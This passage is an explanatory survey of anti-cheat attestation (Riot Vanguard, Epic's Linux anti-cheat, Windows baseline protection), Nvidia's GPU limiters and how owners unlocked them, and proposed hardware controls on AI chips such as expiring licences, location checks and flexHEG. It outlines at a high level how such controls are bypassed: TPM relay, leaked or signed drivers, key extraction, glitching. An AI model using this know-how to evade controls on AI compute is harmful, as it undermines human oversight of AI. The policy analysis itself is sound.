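In 2024, Riot defended Vanguard's kernel driver by saying that it would not "wait around for the PC platform" to provide enough security (mirageofpenguins, *Vanguard x LoL Retrospective*). By June 2026, Riot considered some PCs secure enough that Vanguard no longer had to load when Windows starts. On these machines, an on-demand mode lets the driver start with the game and stop when the player leaves (Riot Games, *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space*).

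Vanguard used to start with Windows to detect every driver that loaded after it. TweakTown's *Vanguard no longer has to run at startup* reports that Riot and Microsoft's Xbox security team developed a replacement, a Windows report listing every driver loaded since start-up. Vanguard reads the list when the game begins, so a cheat's driver cannot hide by loading while Vanguard is off, provided the list is accurate.

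On-demand mode has six conditions. The PC must run Windows 11 version 25H2 or later, which can produce the report. It must also have Secure Boot, TPM 2.0, memory integrity, an IOMMU and virtualization-based security (the hypervisor-isolated part of Windows that memory integrity relies on) switched on.

Vanguard can see from the list which drivers loaded, but not what they did. If a signed driver has an unreported flaw, a cheat could exploit it before the game starts and leave only an innocent-looking entry. An always-on driver is more likely to notice such an attack, but it can miss it too.

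Jacobs reports in *Riot's always-on anti-cheat is finally getting an off switch* that about 35 percent of players already met all six conditions. GosuGamers' *Riot Games Vanguard On-Demand lets LoL, Valorant and 2XKO players run anti-cheat* reports that only about 3 percent lacked the necessary hardware. Roughly 62 percent therefore had suitable hardware but needed to update Windows or the firmware, or to turn on settings that are often off by default. Players who did not meet the conditions could keep playing with Vanguard running permanently.

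Riot expects the qualifying share to grow by 1 to 2 percent a month, according to GSMinfo's *Античит Riot больше не будет запускаться вместе с Windows на некоторых ПК*. If that means percentage points, everyone with suitable hardware would qualify in two and a half to five years. Players with such hardware can qualify in an evening by changing their settings themselves.

### Epic's eight requirements for Linux

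Epic Games kept Fortnite off Linux for years because it doubted it could control cheating there. Anyone can change and rebuild the Linux kernel, and companies and volunteers publish many versions of the system. In 2022 Epic's chief executive, Tim Sweeney, cited the variety of kernels as his reason, according to Digital Trends' *Epic is rebuilding its anti-cheat tech to finally bring Fortnite to Linux*. Riot had given a similar reason for shutting out Linux players.

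In October 2026, Epic Games' *Awesome Gaming on Linux Without Cheating* (2026) announced a new version of Easy Anti-Cheat that has no kernel driver. It relies instead on security features that Linux already has, and on small programs that the kernel checks before running them inside itself, a technology called eBPF. Epic requires eight things of the PC, which Linux Stans' *Fortnite Is Coming to Linux, But There Is a Catch* (2026) explains individually:

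| Requirement | What it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| Kernel and drivers signed with a key Epic recognises | A modified kernel that gives the anti-cheat false information |
| TPM 2.0 | Software that rewrites the record of the start-up |
| Secure Boot, using only recognised keys | Cheats that load before the kernel |
| Measured boot | Start-up code that leaves no record |
| IOMMU switched on, except on handhelds | Expansion cards that read the game's memory |
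| Kernel lockdown in integrity mode | An administrator who alters the kernel while it runs |
| Kexec switched off | Replacing the kernel after start-up without a new entry in the TPM's record |
| The BPF security module | Other programs that read or change the game's memory |

Epic's lockdown requirement is a large departure from ordinary Linux practice, in which a PC's administrator can do anything, including write directly to physical memory. Under Epic's rules, the owner has to give up that power and can regain it only by restarting the PC.

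Epic's list of recognised keys initially had nine entries, including the keys of Ubuntu, Fedora and Debian and the Microsoft certificate that lets most distributions start on a PC with Secure Boot. Epic maintains the list for now, but wants to publish it as open source and let the community propose additions. A PC fails the check if its owner builds a kernel and signs it with their own key. Many PCs whose owners don't think they have modified anything also fail, because some distributions build Nvidia's graphics driver on the PC and sign it with a key created there.

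A failed check produces an error message but no ban. Owners can keep two start-up options, one that meets Epic's rules and one with their own kernel. Linux Stans found that some users thought this would cover most cases, since few people both build kernels and play Fortnite. Others objected to a game company deciding which distributions are acceptable. Several asked what data the service collects, which Epic's technical announcement did not describe in detail.

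Fortnite reached Linux in beta on December 2, 2026. Epic Games' *EAC Linux v2 Brings Fortnite to Linux in Beta* (2026) lists Bazzite, CachyOS, Fedora, Omarchy and Ubuntu as the distributions on which it had worked. Epic still excludes Linux players from tournaments. It also excludes the best-known Linux gaming devices, Valve's Steam Deck and its living-room PC, the Steam Machine, because they lack the Secure Boot support that the new system needs. Epic says Valve must either add that support or help find an alternative.

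Epic does not require attestation for all of its games. In April 2026, Rocket League (2026) began to require Easy Anti-Cheat for online play but continued to support Linux and the Steam Deck. Fortnite has much stricter rules, which suggests that the choice depends on how much a publisher expects cheating to damage a particular game.

### Some TPM signed the report, but which one?

The day after Epic announced its plan, the Linux security developer Matthew Garrett argued in *Epic's EAC2 v2 seems fairly easily bypassable* (2026) that owners could get around it. He accepts that a server can confirm that a report came from a genuine TPM, because each chip has a key and a certificate from its manufacturer. But he says the server can't confirm that the TPM belongs to the PC running the game.

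A TPM signs whatever measurements it receives, which normally come from the PC's own firmware and bootloader. But an owner who can open the machine may be able to get a genuine TPM to sign the measurements of an approved system while the PC is running a modified kernel. The signature would be valid and the measurements would match the expected ones, even though the PC had started differently. The modified kernel could then give false data to Epic's eBPF programs, which rely on the kernel for their data.

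Garrett thinks the problem affects attestation on nearly all PCs outside companies. A company can record which TPM is in each laptop before giving it to an employee, and later reject reports from any other chip. Microsoft's *Control the health of Windows devices* describes attestation in this setting, where the company manages the machines and sets the rules. A game publisher has no such record because it first encounters a player's PC when the player connects. By then, a cheater's PC may already be sending another chip's report.

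Garrett nevertheless concedes that the system may be good enough. He estimates that the necessary hardware costs about $20, which he thinks probably wouldn't deter cheaters, though it might. If the publisher catches a cheater in some other way, it can also ban the TPM, and the cheater has to get another one.

Bans would deter cheaters more than the initial price would. League of Legends accounts cost about $2, so a ban that also covers the chip raises the cost of returning from $2 to about $22. Four bans in a month would add $80, a substantial sum even for customers who pay $100 or more a month for a cheat. But this works only if the publisher keeps detecting cheaters by other means, because attestation makes each detection more expensive for the cheater but does little against a cheat that is never detected.

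A report can also be accurate and still miss cheating. For example, screen-reading cheats that run on a second computer do not change how the gaming PC starts up, so the PC passes the check.

### One question that any Windows app can ask

Until 2026, an app developer who wanted to check a PC in this way had to build the test. Microsoft announced a standard one on November 17. Microsoft's *A verifiable security state with Windows baseline protection* (2026) describes eight criteria, which Windows combines into a single answer. A PC passes only if it meets all of them:

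1. It has a security processor, or TPM.
2. Secure Boot is on.
3. Virtualization-based security is on.
4. Memory integrity is on.
5. Windows loads only signed drivers.
6. Those drivers meet Microsoft's certification rules.
7. Nobody can use a kernel debugger to get around Windows's protections.
8. Windows blocks drivers with known flaws.

Windows uses the TPM's measurements to evaluate the PC as it starts. Turning off any of the protections requires a restart, so an app needs to check only once per session. The app can ask whether the PC passes or which protections are missing, but an owner who controls the kernel could falsify either of those answers on the PC itself. For higher-stakes uses, the app can request a signed token, which is much harder to forge and which the developer's server verifies.

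The list omits the IOMMU. Game publishers concerned about DMA cheats would therefore still need a check of their own.

The test is in preview, with general release planned for 2027. Adobe, Battle.net, 1Password, the app launcher Raycast and the exam company Schoolyear are early partners. According to Mynavi News' *Windows 11に新セキュリティ機能、設定によってはアプリが起動できなくなる可能性* (2026), Schoolyear wants to check students' PCs before an exam, while Adobe hopes the test will help it detect counterfeit software. None of the partners has announced that it will lock out PCs that fail.

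Some PCs will fail the check because their owners followed Microsoft's advice. TechSpot's *Windows 11 will soon grade your PC's security* (2026) points out that in 2022 Microsoft suggested turning off memory integrity to make games run faster. In October 2026 Windows began switching the feature on automatically, but not on PCs whose owners had turned it off by hand. PCs whose owners disabled Secure Boot to install Linux alongside Windows will also fail. Windows Central's *Windows 11 is getting a security checkup* says that a failed check does not mean a PC is infected, and that Windows will keep working.

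Owners can still change all these settings. Administrators can turn off the 2026 driver policy, for example, but the PC would then probably fail the new test, and an app could withhold its service. Schoen warned of this kind of pressure in 2003.

### What owners get in return

The change is an improvement for many Valorant players. A driver with full control of the PC now runs for a few hours a week instead of all the time, so a flaw in it is less likely to crash the machine or let an attacker in. The settings that Riot requires also protect against ordinary malware. FACEIT used to tell players to turn memory integrity off, whereas the new rules from Riot and Microsoft push them to turn it on.

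However, the driver still has the same powers while the game is running, and attestation introduces a privacy problem. A signed report need not identify the PC. An exam service, for instance, only has to know that a student's machine meets the standard. But a game publisher that wants its bans to last must recognise the same TPM under a new account. The chip's permanent key survives a reinstallation of Windows, so it can link accounts that a player had good reasons to keep separate. If the PC is sold, a ban may pass to the next owner.

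These checks also restrict people who don't cheat. Riot lets players with older machines leave Vanguard on, but Battlefield 6 doesn't run on a PC without Secure Boot. GamingOnLinux (2025) describes kernel-level anti-cheat as a continuing obstacle for the Steam Machine, since many large publishers won't accept the weaker protection they have had on Linux. Epic's system gives some Linux players access for the first time, but only if they use a kernel someone else has approved.

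The ready-made test, baseline protection, is the kind of remote check most likely to spread. Building an attestation system is expensive, so mainly companies with a serious cheating or fraud problem have done it. Baseline protection lets developers with much weaker reasons require the same kind of check at almost no cost. Microsoft plans to raise the standard over time, so a PC that passes in 2027 may fail a later version even if its owner has changed nothing.

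Android already has a similar service, Google's Play Integrity, which lets an app's developer request a verdict on the phone and on whether someone has altered the app. Its three levels range from basic checks to a strong level that, on recent versions of Android, requires evidence from the phone's hardware and a security update within the past year. As on Windows, the developer decides what to do with the verdict, and many banking apps won't run on phones that fail.

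A device's result does not always reflect how secure it is. GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, receives prompt updates but passes only the basic level because Google has not certified it. A certified phone that has not been updated for years can pass the middle level. App developers can choose to recognise GrapheneOS's keys, much as Epic can add a Linux distribution to its list, but few have done so.

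Phone makers install the attestation key at the factory, which ties it more closely to the device than a TPM is tied to a home PC. Even so, keys have leaked from some models, and people have used them to make modified phones pass the strongest check. Google revokes the leaked keys it finds, but many older phones share one key with thousands of others of the same model, so revoking it can also make honest owners' phones fail. Newer phones get short-lived keys from Google's servers, so a leaked key is useful for less time, but the phone depends on Google for each replacement.

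## Graphics cards that limit their own workloads, 2021 to 2026

A game publisher can keep turning away a PC that fails its checks, but a graphics card maker has no such control after the sale, so any limit on what a card may compute has to be in the card or its driver. Nvidia has put several such limits on GeForce, its line of cards for home users, and they are the closest precedent for restricting AI on home computers. The best-documented one targeted people who mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

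Until September 2022, an Ethereum miner's computer put guesses and some recent data through a hash function, and Ethereum paid the miner if a result fell below a set number. The number of guesses per second, called the hash rate, therefore determined a miner's income. Each guess required reading from unpredictable places in a table of several gigabytes. Graphics cards have very fast memory, so miners bought them in bulk, and by early 2021 gamers struggled to find any.

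### How the RTX 3060 recognised a miner

On February 18, 2021, a week before the GeForce RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia announced that the card would mine Ethereum at about half its normal speed. According to *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), the driver reduced the hash rate when it detected particular attributes of the Ethereum algorithm. Notebookcheck puts the limited speed at 25 million guesses a second (25 MH/s), compared with 45 to 50 MH/s without the limit.

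Owners could have bypassed a limit that was only in the driver by installing an altered copy. An Nvidia spokesman said there was also a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware, as TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* reports. Nvidia did not publish the details, but the card rejected firmware or drivers that Nvidia had not signed, and the signed driver monitored for mining. The driver also checked for a narrow link to the motherboard and for the lack of a monitor, both common when miners connect many cards to one motherboard.

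Ethereum mining was unusually easy to recognise because every miner had to run the same algorithm. The rest of the network would have rejected results from any other.

Nvidia offered miners a separate line of cards, called CMP, without display outputs. Gamers couldn't use these cards, so miners couldn't resell them in competition with new GeForce cards. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* lists the fastest CMP card at 86 MH/s and 320 watts, while a GeForce RTX 3080, which had no limiter at the time, reached 98 MH/s on 224 watts. Miners therefore had more reason to attack the limiter than to buy CMP cards.

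### The driver that Nvidia signed by mistake

Nobody had to attack the first version of the limiter, because in March 2021 Nvidia released a test driver, 470.05, that lacked part of it. Two German websites found that the RTX 3060 could mine at full speed with this driver. Nvidia said the driver had "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it.

Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explained that withdrawing the driver would not help because it had a genuine signature and no expiry date, and copies were already circulating. Attackers on Windows exploit the same weakness when they install an old signed driver on a target machine. The damage was smaller than it might have been because industrial miners preferred Linux, this driver was for Windows, and the check for narrow links still worked. Even so,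 Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 could earn about $5 a day.

Nvidia could not stop cards it had already sold from working with the driver, but from mid-May 2021 new RTX 3060 cards required a more recent one. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, guessed that Nvidia had burned fuses in the chip to block older firmware, as console makers do. According to Windows Central's *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti*, Nvidia also extended the limiter that month to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate" (LHR).

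### From half speed back to full speed

The second version of the limiter worked fully for about three months. In August 2021, an update to the mining program NBMiner raised limited cards from 50 percent of full speed to between 68 and 70 percent, as TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) reports. In May 2022, NiceHash, another maker of mining software, restored full speed on every limited model except two. The website Benchmark.pl confirmed the result, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022). The two exceptions had a third version of the limiter, and NiceHash recovered most of their speed within weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

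| Limiter | Cards | What lifted it | Share of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | RTX 3060, from February 2021 | Nvidia's test driver, March 2021 | About 100%, in some set-ups |
| Second version | Most RTX 30 cards made from May 2021 | NBMiner, August 2021 | 68–70% |
| Second version | The same cards | NiceHash, May 2022 | 100% |
| Third version | RTX 3050 and RTX 3080 12GB, from 2022 | NiceHash, weeks later | 90% |

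Mann's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* reproduces NiceHash's own figures, including about 98 MH/s for the 10-gigabyte RTX 3080. AnandTech had listed the same speed for that model before Nvidia limited it. NiceHash did not explain its method, presumably to stop Nvidia from blocking it. The unlock was built into the mining program, so applying it took almost no effort.

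The limiter was still more useful to Nvidia than these breaks suggest, because, like copy protection on a new game, it only had to last while breaking it was worth a lot of money. The second version halved miners' speed for three months and cut it by roughly 30 percent for another nine. Ethereum's price was falling by the time the limiter was fully unlocked, and four months later Ethereum switched to a system without miners.

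It's harder to tell whether the limiter got more cards to gamers. Mann wrote in May 2022 that high-end cards were only just returning to their list prices, a year after Nvidia had extended the limiter to those cards. But demand from gamers was also high and chips were scarce, so prices might have been higher without it.

In October 2022 Nvidia removed the hashrate limiter with a new driver, without mentioning it in the release notes. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) interpreted the removal as an attempt to sell off old stock. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* found this implausible because mining was no longer profitable even at full speed. In PC Gamer's test on a surviving cryptocurrency related to Ethereum, the driver raised an RTX 3080 Ti's hashrate from 75 to over 103 MH/s.

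### The Lapsus$ theft

In February 2022, while miners were still limited to about 70 percent, an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network. It claimed to have taken up to a terabyte of data, including source code for drivers and firmware. Packet Storm's *Cybercriminals Who Breached Nvidia Issue One Of The Most Unusual Demands Ever* reports that the group first demanded an update removing the limiter from all RTX 30 cards, rather than money. According to ThreatDown's *Nvidia, the ransomware breach with some plot twists*, the group added a demand on March 1 that Nvidia make its drivers open source, with a deadline of March 4.

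Nvidia refused to remove the limiter, and the group leaked the credentials of more than 71,000 employees, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials*. The leaked files also included two expired Nvidia code-signing certificates, which criminals soon used to sign malware. Windows would still load drivers signed with the expired certificates.

Lapsus$ also claimed to be selling a bypass for the second version of the limiter. HotHardware's *Hackers Threaten NVIDIA With 1TB Data Leak* notes that a supposed unlocking tool containing malware had circulated the week before.

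NiceHash announced its full unlock about ten weeks after the theft. The two may be connected, but nobody has shown that they are. There is also no evidence that the demand for open-source drivers led Nvidia to publish the kernel part of its Linux driver later in 2022. Tweakers' *Nvidia gaat standaard de opensourceversie van zijn Linux-gpu-drivers installeren* says this code later became the default. The code depends on a processor inside the card that runs Nvidia's own firmware, so Nvidia could open the driver and still keep control of the card.

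### Half-speed arithmetic for AI

In October 2026, hobbyists removed a limit that affects AI directly. AI programs spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the results. They often store the numbers in 16 bits to save memory, but adding in 16 bits causes rounding errors. In the common FP16 format, a total that grows by 1 at a time gets stuck at 2,048 because the format cannot represent 2,049. Programs therefore usually multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits.

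On GeForce RTX 20, 30 and 40 cards, that combination ran at half the speed of the version with 16-bit totals. Nvidia's professional cards with the RTX 20 and 30 chip designs have no such limit and cost much more. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* points out that the slower rate is in Nvidia's published specifications, although Infobae's *Modders duplican el rendimiento de IA de placas de video Nvidia* (2026) says that Nvidia had never publicly acknowledged the limit. Nvidia has not officially explained it, according to Comptoir Hardware's *Des moddeurs lèvent une limitation des Tensor Cores sur les GeForce RTX* (2026).

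The limit failed because the card trusted code that Nvidia had signed, and that code contained a flaw. Windows's driver checks fail for the same reason. Tom's Hardware traces the discovery to work on one of Nvidia's old CMP mining cards. Other programmers then adapted it to gaming cards, and one of them said that the exploits were not his ideas.

Headlines said the change doubled AI performance. It did double the peak rate on some cards, but real tasks gained less:

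| Measurement | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Peak rate, RTX 4090 | 100% (165.6 to 331.6 trillion operations a second) |
| Multiplying large tables in FP16, RTX 4090 | 12–34% |
| Multiplying large tables, RTX 3090 Ti | 35–94%, depending on the number format |
| Generating images | 56–59% |
| Processing a chatbot's prompt, RTX 30 cards | 14–36% |
| Producing a chatbot's answer, RTX 30 cards | Almost none |
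| Playing games | None |

Power limits are one reason for the difference. A card already drawing all the power it is allowed can't do twice as much work, and some RTX 3090 cards with a low power cap gained only 25 percent in matrix multiplication.

Memory explains why chatbots do not answer faster. A chatbot produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the card has to read nearly the whole model from memory. Suppose a model has 5 billion parameters and takes up 10 gigabytes. An RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so one pass through the model takes 10 milliseconds. Each parameter needs about two operations per token. At the card's peak rates, the times are:

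| Task | Reading the model | Arithmetic with the limit | Arithmetic without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing a 2,000-token prompt | 10 ms | 121 ms | 60 ms |
| Producing one token of the answer | 10 ms | 0.06 ms | 0.03 ms |

The card can process all of the prompt's tokens in one pass, so arithmetic takes most of the time and removing the limit helps. While generating the answer, the card finishes its arithmetic long before the next part of the model arrives from memory, even with the limit on. Limiting arithmetic is therefore a poor way to slow a home chatbot. Limiting memory speed would slow it, but would also slow games unless the card could distinguish between them.

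Infobae reports that two outside websites, TechPowerUp and ThePCEnthusiast, checked the results. Most of the figures that Tom's Hardware collected come from the projects' developers or from individual owners, often with one card each. Hardwareluxx's *Mod löst Bremse der Tensor-Kerne in GeForce-Karten* says the change cannot damage a card, but two of the projects warn that it might. *Modder Unlocks AI Tensor Core Limits* describes the change as stable only on RTX 30 cards.

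About a week later, another project made the change easier to apply on Windows PCs. Tom's Hardware's *Open-source USB tool unlocks Nvidia's half-speed GPU AI limiter on Windows* reports that the tool has to run again every time the PC starts and cannot get around anti-cheat systems that require Secure Boot. So some owners may have to choose between faster AI and a particular game each time they switch on the PC. Coverage up to early December mentions no countermeasure from Nvidia.

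### A replacement driver written with AI

At the end of November 2026, the developer Eric Hartford and his company QuixiAI published nvdriver, a Linux driver that replaces the kernel part of Nvidia's own. Cybernews' *Developer reverse-engineers Nvidia driver, unlocks more performance by removing artificial software locks* quotes Hartford's complaint that Nvidia's driver contains a "deliberate, centralized software-locking system" that treats cards differently by market. His driver leaves out those locks and is meant to let GeForce cards exchange data directly, which helps when an AI model is too big for one card, and to remove limits on video encoding and on sharing a card between virtual machines.

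A new driver can lift restrictions that only Nvidia's driver enforces, but not those that the card's firmware or chip also enforces. nvdriver still needs Nvidia's firmware and its software for applications, as Tom's Hardware's *New open-source Linux Nvidia GPU driver unlocks hidden performance and features* explains.

The project's main performance gain comes largely from a higher memory clock speed. On the Tesla V100, a data-centre card from 2017, the developers measured 26.8 percent more memory bandwidth with nvdriver than with Nvidia's driver, but nvdriver had also raised the memory's clock speed by 26.2 percent, from 877.5 to 1,107 MHz. Gerke reports in *NVIDIA-Treiber per Reverse Engineering nachgebaut* that the two drivers perform about equally at the same clock speed. The developers have since stopped raising the clock by default because it made some machines unstable.

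Linuxiac notes that nobody has independently verified the performance claims. The driver is supposed to work with nine generations of cards, but most of the testing has been on the V100 and its relatives. IlSoftware.it's *nvdriver sfida i driver NVIDIA* says that for other generations the developers had often checked the code without running it on a card. *Для видеокарт GeForce появился альтернативный драйвер, разработанный энтузиастами* (2026) lists only three GeForce models among the cards the developers had tested. Version 0.2, released on December 1, added fixes from tests on real RTX 40 cards, according to Root.cz's *Ovladač nvdriver 0.2 dostal instalační skript a podporu řady RTX 4000*. One user has run AI software on an RTX 4090, while others have reported crashes on different cards.

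### Does AI make breaks cheaper to find?

The developers of nvdriver say they used AI to work out what Nvidia's driver does and to write the replacement. Writing such a driver would normally be a large job for specialists, and the developers had a working version for at least one family of cards. They have not published how many hours it took or how much of the work the AI did.

Tom's Hardware's *Meet the modders porting ringfenced DLSS features to older GPUs* describes two smaller cases from 2026 involving DLSS, Nvidia's set of AI features for games. A modder known as Uncle Burrito used Anthropic's Claude to study a new feature written for RTX 50 cards, and had it running on RTX 40 cards less than a day after the file appeared. Another modder, a physics student called Dashdogy, spent about a week getting a different RTX 50 feature to work on RTX 40 cards, where earlier modders had got only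 a black screen. The result felt sluggish, so he used an OpenAI model adapted for security research to find the cause, then fixed it. Tom's Hardware tested his version extensively and thought the results stood out.

These cases suggest that AI is lowering the cost of finding a break in software restrictions (F in the earlier cost formula). The size of the drop is unknown because nobody timed the same people without AI, and failed attempts rarely make the news. Uncle Burrito's target was also easy. Most of the code already suited the older cards, and Nvidia later said it would support them itself. The Switch 2 jailbreak, done with help from Codex, is another example, but nobody measured the time saved there either.

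None of these cases shows AI reducing m, the cost per device, which Microsoft had deliberately made high on the Xbox One.

### Limits that protected prices

These cases are limited evidence that limits on home AI would fail in the same way, because Nvidia's limits mainly divided its customers into groups that pay different prices. Such limits can still serve their purpose when some people get around them. Nvidia loses little if some hobbyists get more from an old GeForce card, as long as large companies keep buying professional ones. It also has other ways to keep those companies buying professional cards, including a driver licence that has forbidden most use of GeForce cards in data centres since late 2017. Nvidia may therefore have spent less on protecting the half-speed limit than it would on a control meant to prevent serious harm. This explanation fits the mining limiter less well,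 because Nvidia defended that limiter publicly and revised it twice.

In other respects, Nvidia's task was easier than blocking forbidden AI models would be. Halving a miner's speed halves the income and can make mining unprofitable, but someone who runs a forbidden model at half speed still gets the answer. A safety control would therefore have to stop the model completely. It would also have to recognise many different models, which people can modify, while Nvidia had to recognise one algorithm that every miner must run in the same way.

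Nvidia also cut the AI speed of the RTX 5090D, a GeForce card for China, by almost 23 percent to meet US export rules, according to Tom's Hardware. Nobody has reported a version of the October break for the RTX 50 generation, which includes this card and has been on sale since January 2025. The developer of the RTX 30 project calls the newest chips "out of scope for this approach", which leaves open whether another approach would work. The limit on RTX 20 cards lasted eight years, but for most of that time few people ran AI models at home, so few had a reason to remove it.

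## Proposals for AI chips and locked model weights, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers and legislators have proposed controls on AI hardware to stop rival states, criminals or careless companies from building or running dangerous AI systems, whereas Nvidia limited its home graphics cards mainly to protect its prices. Some proposals would build the control into the chip, so that the chip works only with a current licence, in an approved country or on approved tasks. Others would encrypt the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and release the key only to approved hardware.

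Training a large model takes thousands of chips, so someone using controlled chips would have to defeat the control thousands of times, and whether that is worthwhile depends on m in the earlier cost formula. A locked model is a file that can be copied, so one successful attack on one machine is enough, even if it is expensive.

### Licences that expire

An early proposal, by Yonadav Shavit in 2023, would only have recorded what chips did. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes it as firmware that regularly saves a snapshot of the model in training and computes the snapshot's hash. Inspectors could later use a sample of chips to check the developer's account of the training.

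In early 2024, researchers at two US think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed AI chips that could enforce rules on their own use. Under RAND's "Offline Licensing" scheme, a chip would fall to 1 percent of its normal performance when its licence expired. Under its "Fixed Set" scheme, a chip could exchange data at high speed only with a pre-approved group of other chips. The CNAS report estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that enough chips would have them four years after that. On that estimate, a programme that began at the end of 2026 would reach wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

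The most detailed licence design that Ansari found is by James Petrie. It works roughly like this:

1. The chip has a usage allowance, which falls as it does calculations.
2. Before the allowance runs out, the chip generates a random number, which goes to the licensing authority.
3. The authority signs a licence that includes this number, so nobody can reuse an old licence.
4. The chip checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer built into it, and refills the allowance.
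5. If no valid licence arrives, the chip stops working.

However, an owner who can make the chip skip the check does not need a licence, because the chip already has everything it needs to calculate. Petrie proposes repeating the check in thousands of small circuits across the chip, each controlling some logic that the chip can't work without. With 10,000 circuits of up to 40,000 transistors each, the checks would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per circuit are enough to include protection against glitching, the type of attack that broke the Xbox One, and against attackers who work out secrets from a chip's power use.

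Networking limits are based on the assumption that training a large model requires very fast links between chips, but start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. A consultation by the US Commerce Department led to a suggested limit of 1 gigabyte a second outside an approved group. Ansari found no published analysis of what limit would stop the largest training runs and still allow legitimate scientific computing.

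### Checking where a chip is

The US restricts exports of its most powerful AI chips to China, but smugglers route some of them through other countries. A location check could reveal this without an inspector. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

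Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server's request and the chip's reply take 4 milliseconds in total, the chip is at most 600 kilometres from the server. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the reply arrive sooner. Servers in several places can narrow down the area. The results are approximate, because signals travel more slowly than light in a vacuum and take indirect routes. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would usually be enough to identify the country.

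Location checks would also be cheap. Ansari cites a study by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne that estimated a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. But timing shows only where the signing key is, so anyone who extracts a chip's key can answer the checks from a computer in an approved city while the chip runs somewhere else.

### FlexHEG, step by step

The most ambitious design combines these ideas. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a system called flexHEG, mainly so that rival states can check one another's promises about AI without learning one another's secrets. It would work as follows:

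1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-resistant enclosure, together with a second chip called the guarantee processor.
2. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt and sign it.
3. The guarantee processor records what the AI chip does and signs claims about it. Processors in many enclosures can combine their records into one claim, for example that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure.
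4. The guarantee processor can also enforce rules, such as blocking a large training run that lacks particular safety features. The power to set the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments.
5. At regular intervals, perhaps every three months, the guarantee processor must install a firmware update. If it doesn't, it blocks the AI chip.
6. If someone tampers with the enclosure, a separate system erases the secrets inside, including the signing key. It can also burn fuses that disable the AI chip permanently.

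Even if the AI chip survives, erasing the key stops the attacker from producing claims that anyone else will accept. The tamper response is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The compulsory updates address a problem that console makers never fully solved, which is that owners avoid updating to keep a jailbreak. They also create a very attractive target. Anyone who could sign an update could rewrite the rules on every device, much as anyone with the leaked key in the PKfail case could approve start-up code on every affected PC. Petrie and colleagues would reduce this danger by publishing the whole design for inspection and, where states share control, requiring several of them to approve changes.

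Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware on a four-point scale. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research, while those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype. The table shows the ratings for the parts of flexHEG, the mechanisms most similar to it, and, for comparison, two existing measures.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Signed claims about training from a guarantee processor | Requires R&D |
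| Counting a chip's calculations | Requires R&D |
| Location checks | Near-term in software, requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
| Licences checked through remote attestation | Near-term on existing commercial hardware, requires R&D to resist hostile states |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Slowing or disabling chips remotely | Requires R&D, and politically speculative |
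| Networking limits built into the chip | Speculative |
| Training runs that need several governments' approval | Speculative |
| Inspections of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Export controls | Currently deployable |

Ansari based these ratings on published work, not hardware tests, and chose the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The ratings are consistent with the views of flexHEG's designers, Petrie and colleagues, who are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. In general, the measures that governments can use today need access to cloud companies, trade records or buildings. Measures that would work inside the chip against an uncooperative owner are still only proposals.

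Ansari does not think a chip has to be impossible to break, and suggests a standard like that of nuclear inspections, where tampering has to leave evidence that an inspector can find. Companies that want to avoid fees or reporting would mostly look for software flaws, while better-funded groups could physically attack some chips. A state with a semiconductor laboratory could probably break into individual chips, but doing this to thousands would be far too expensive. Ansari therefore considers it a greater danger that a state could add a backdoor during design or manufacturing, which would give it a class break.

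### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

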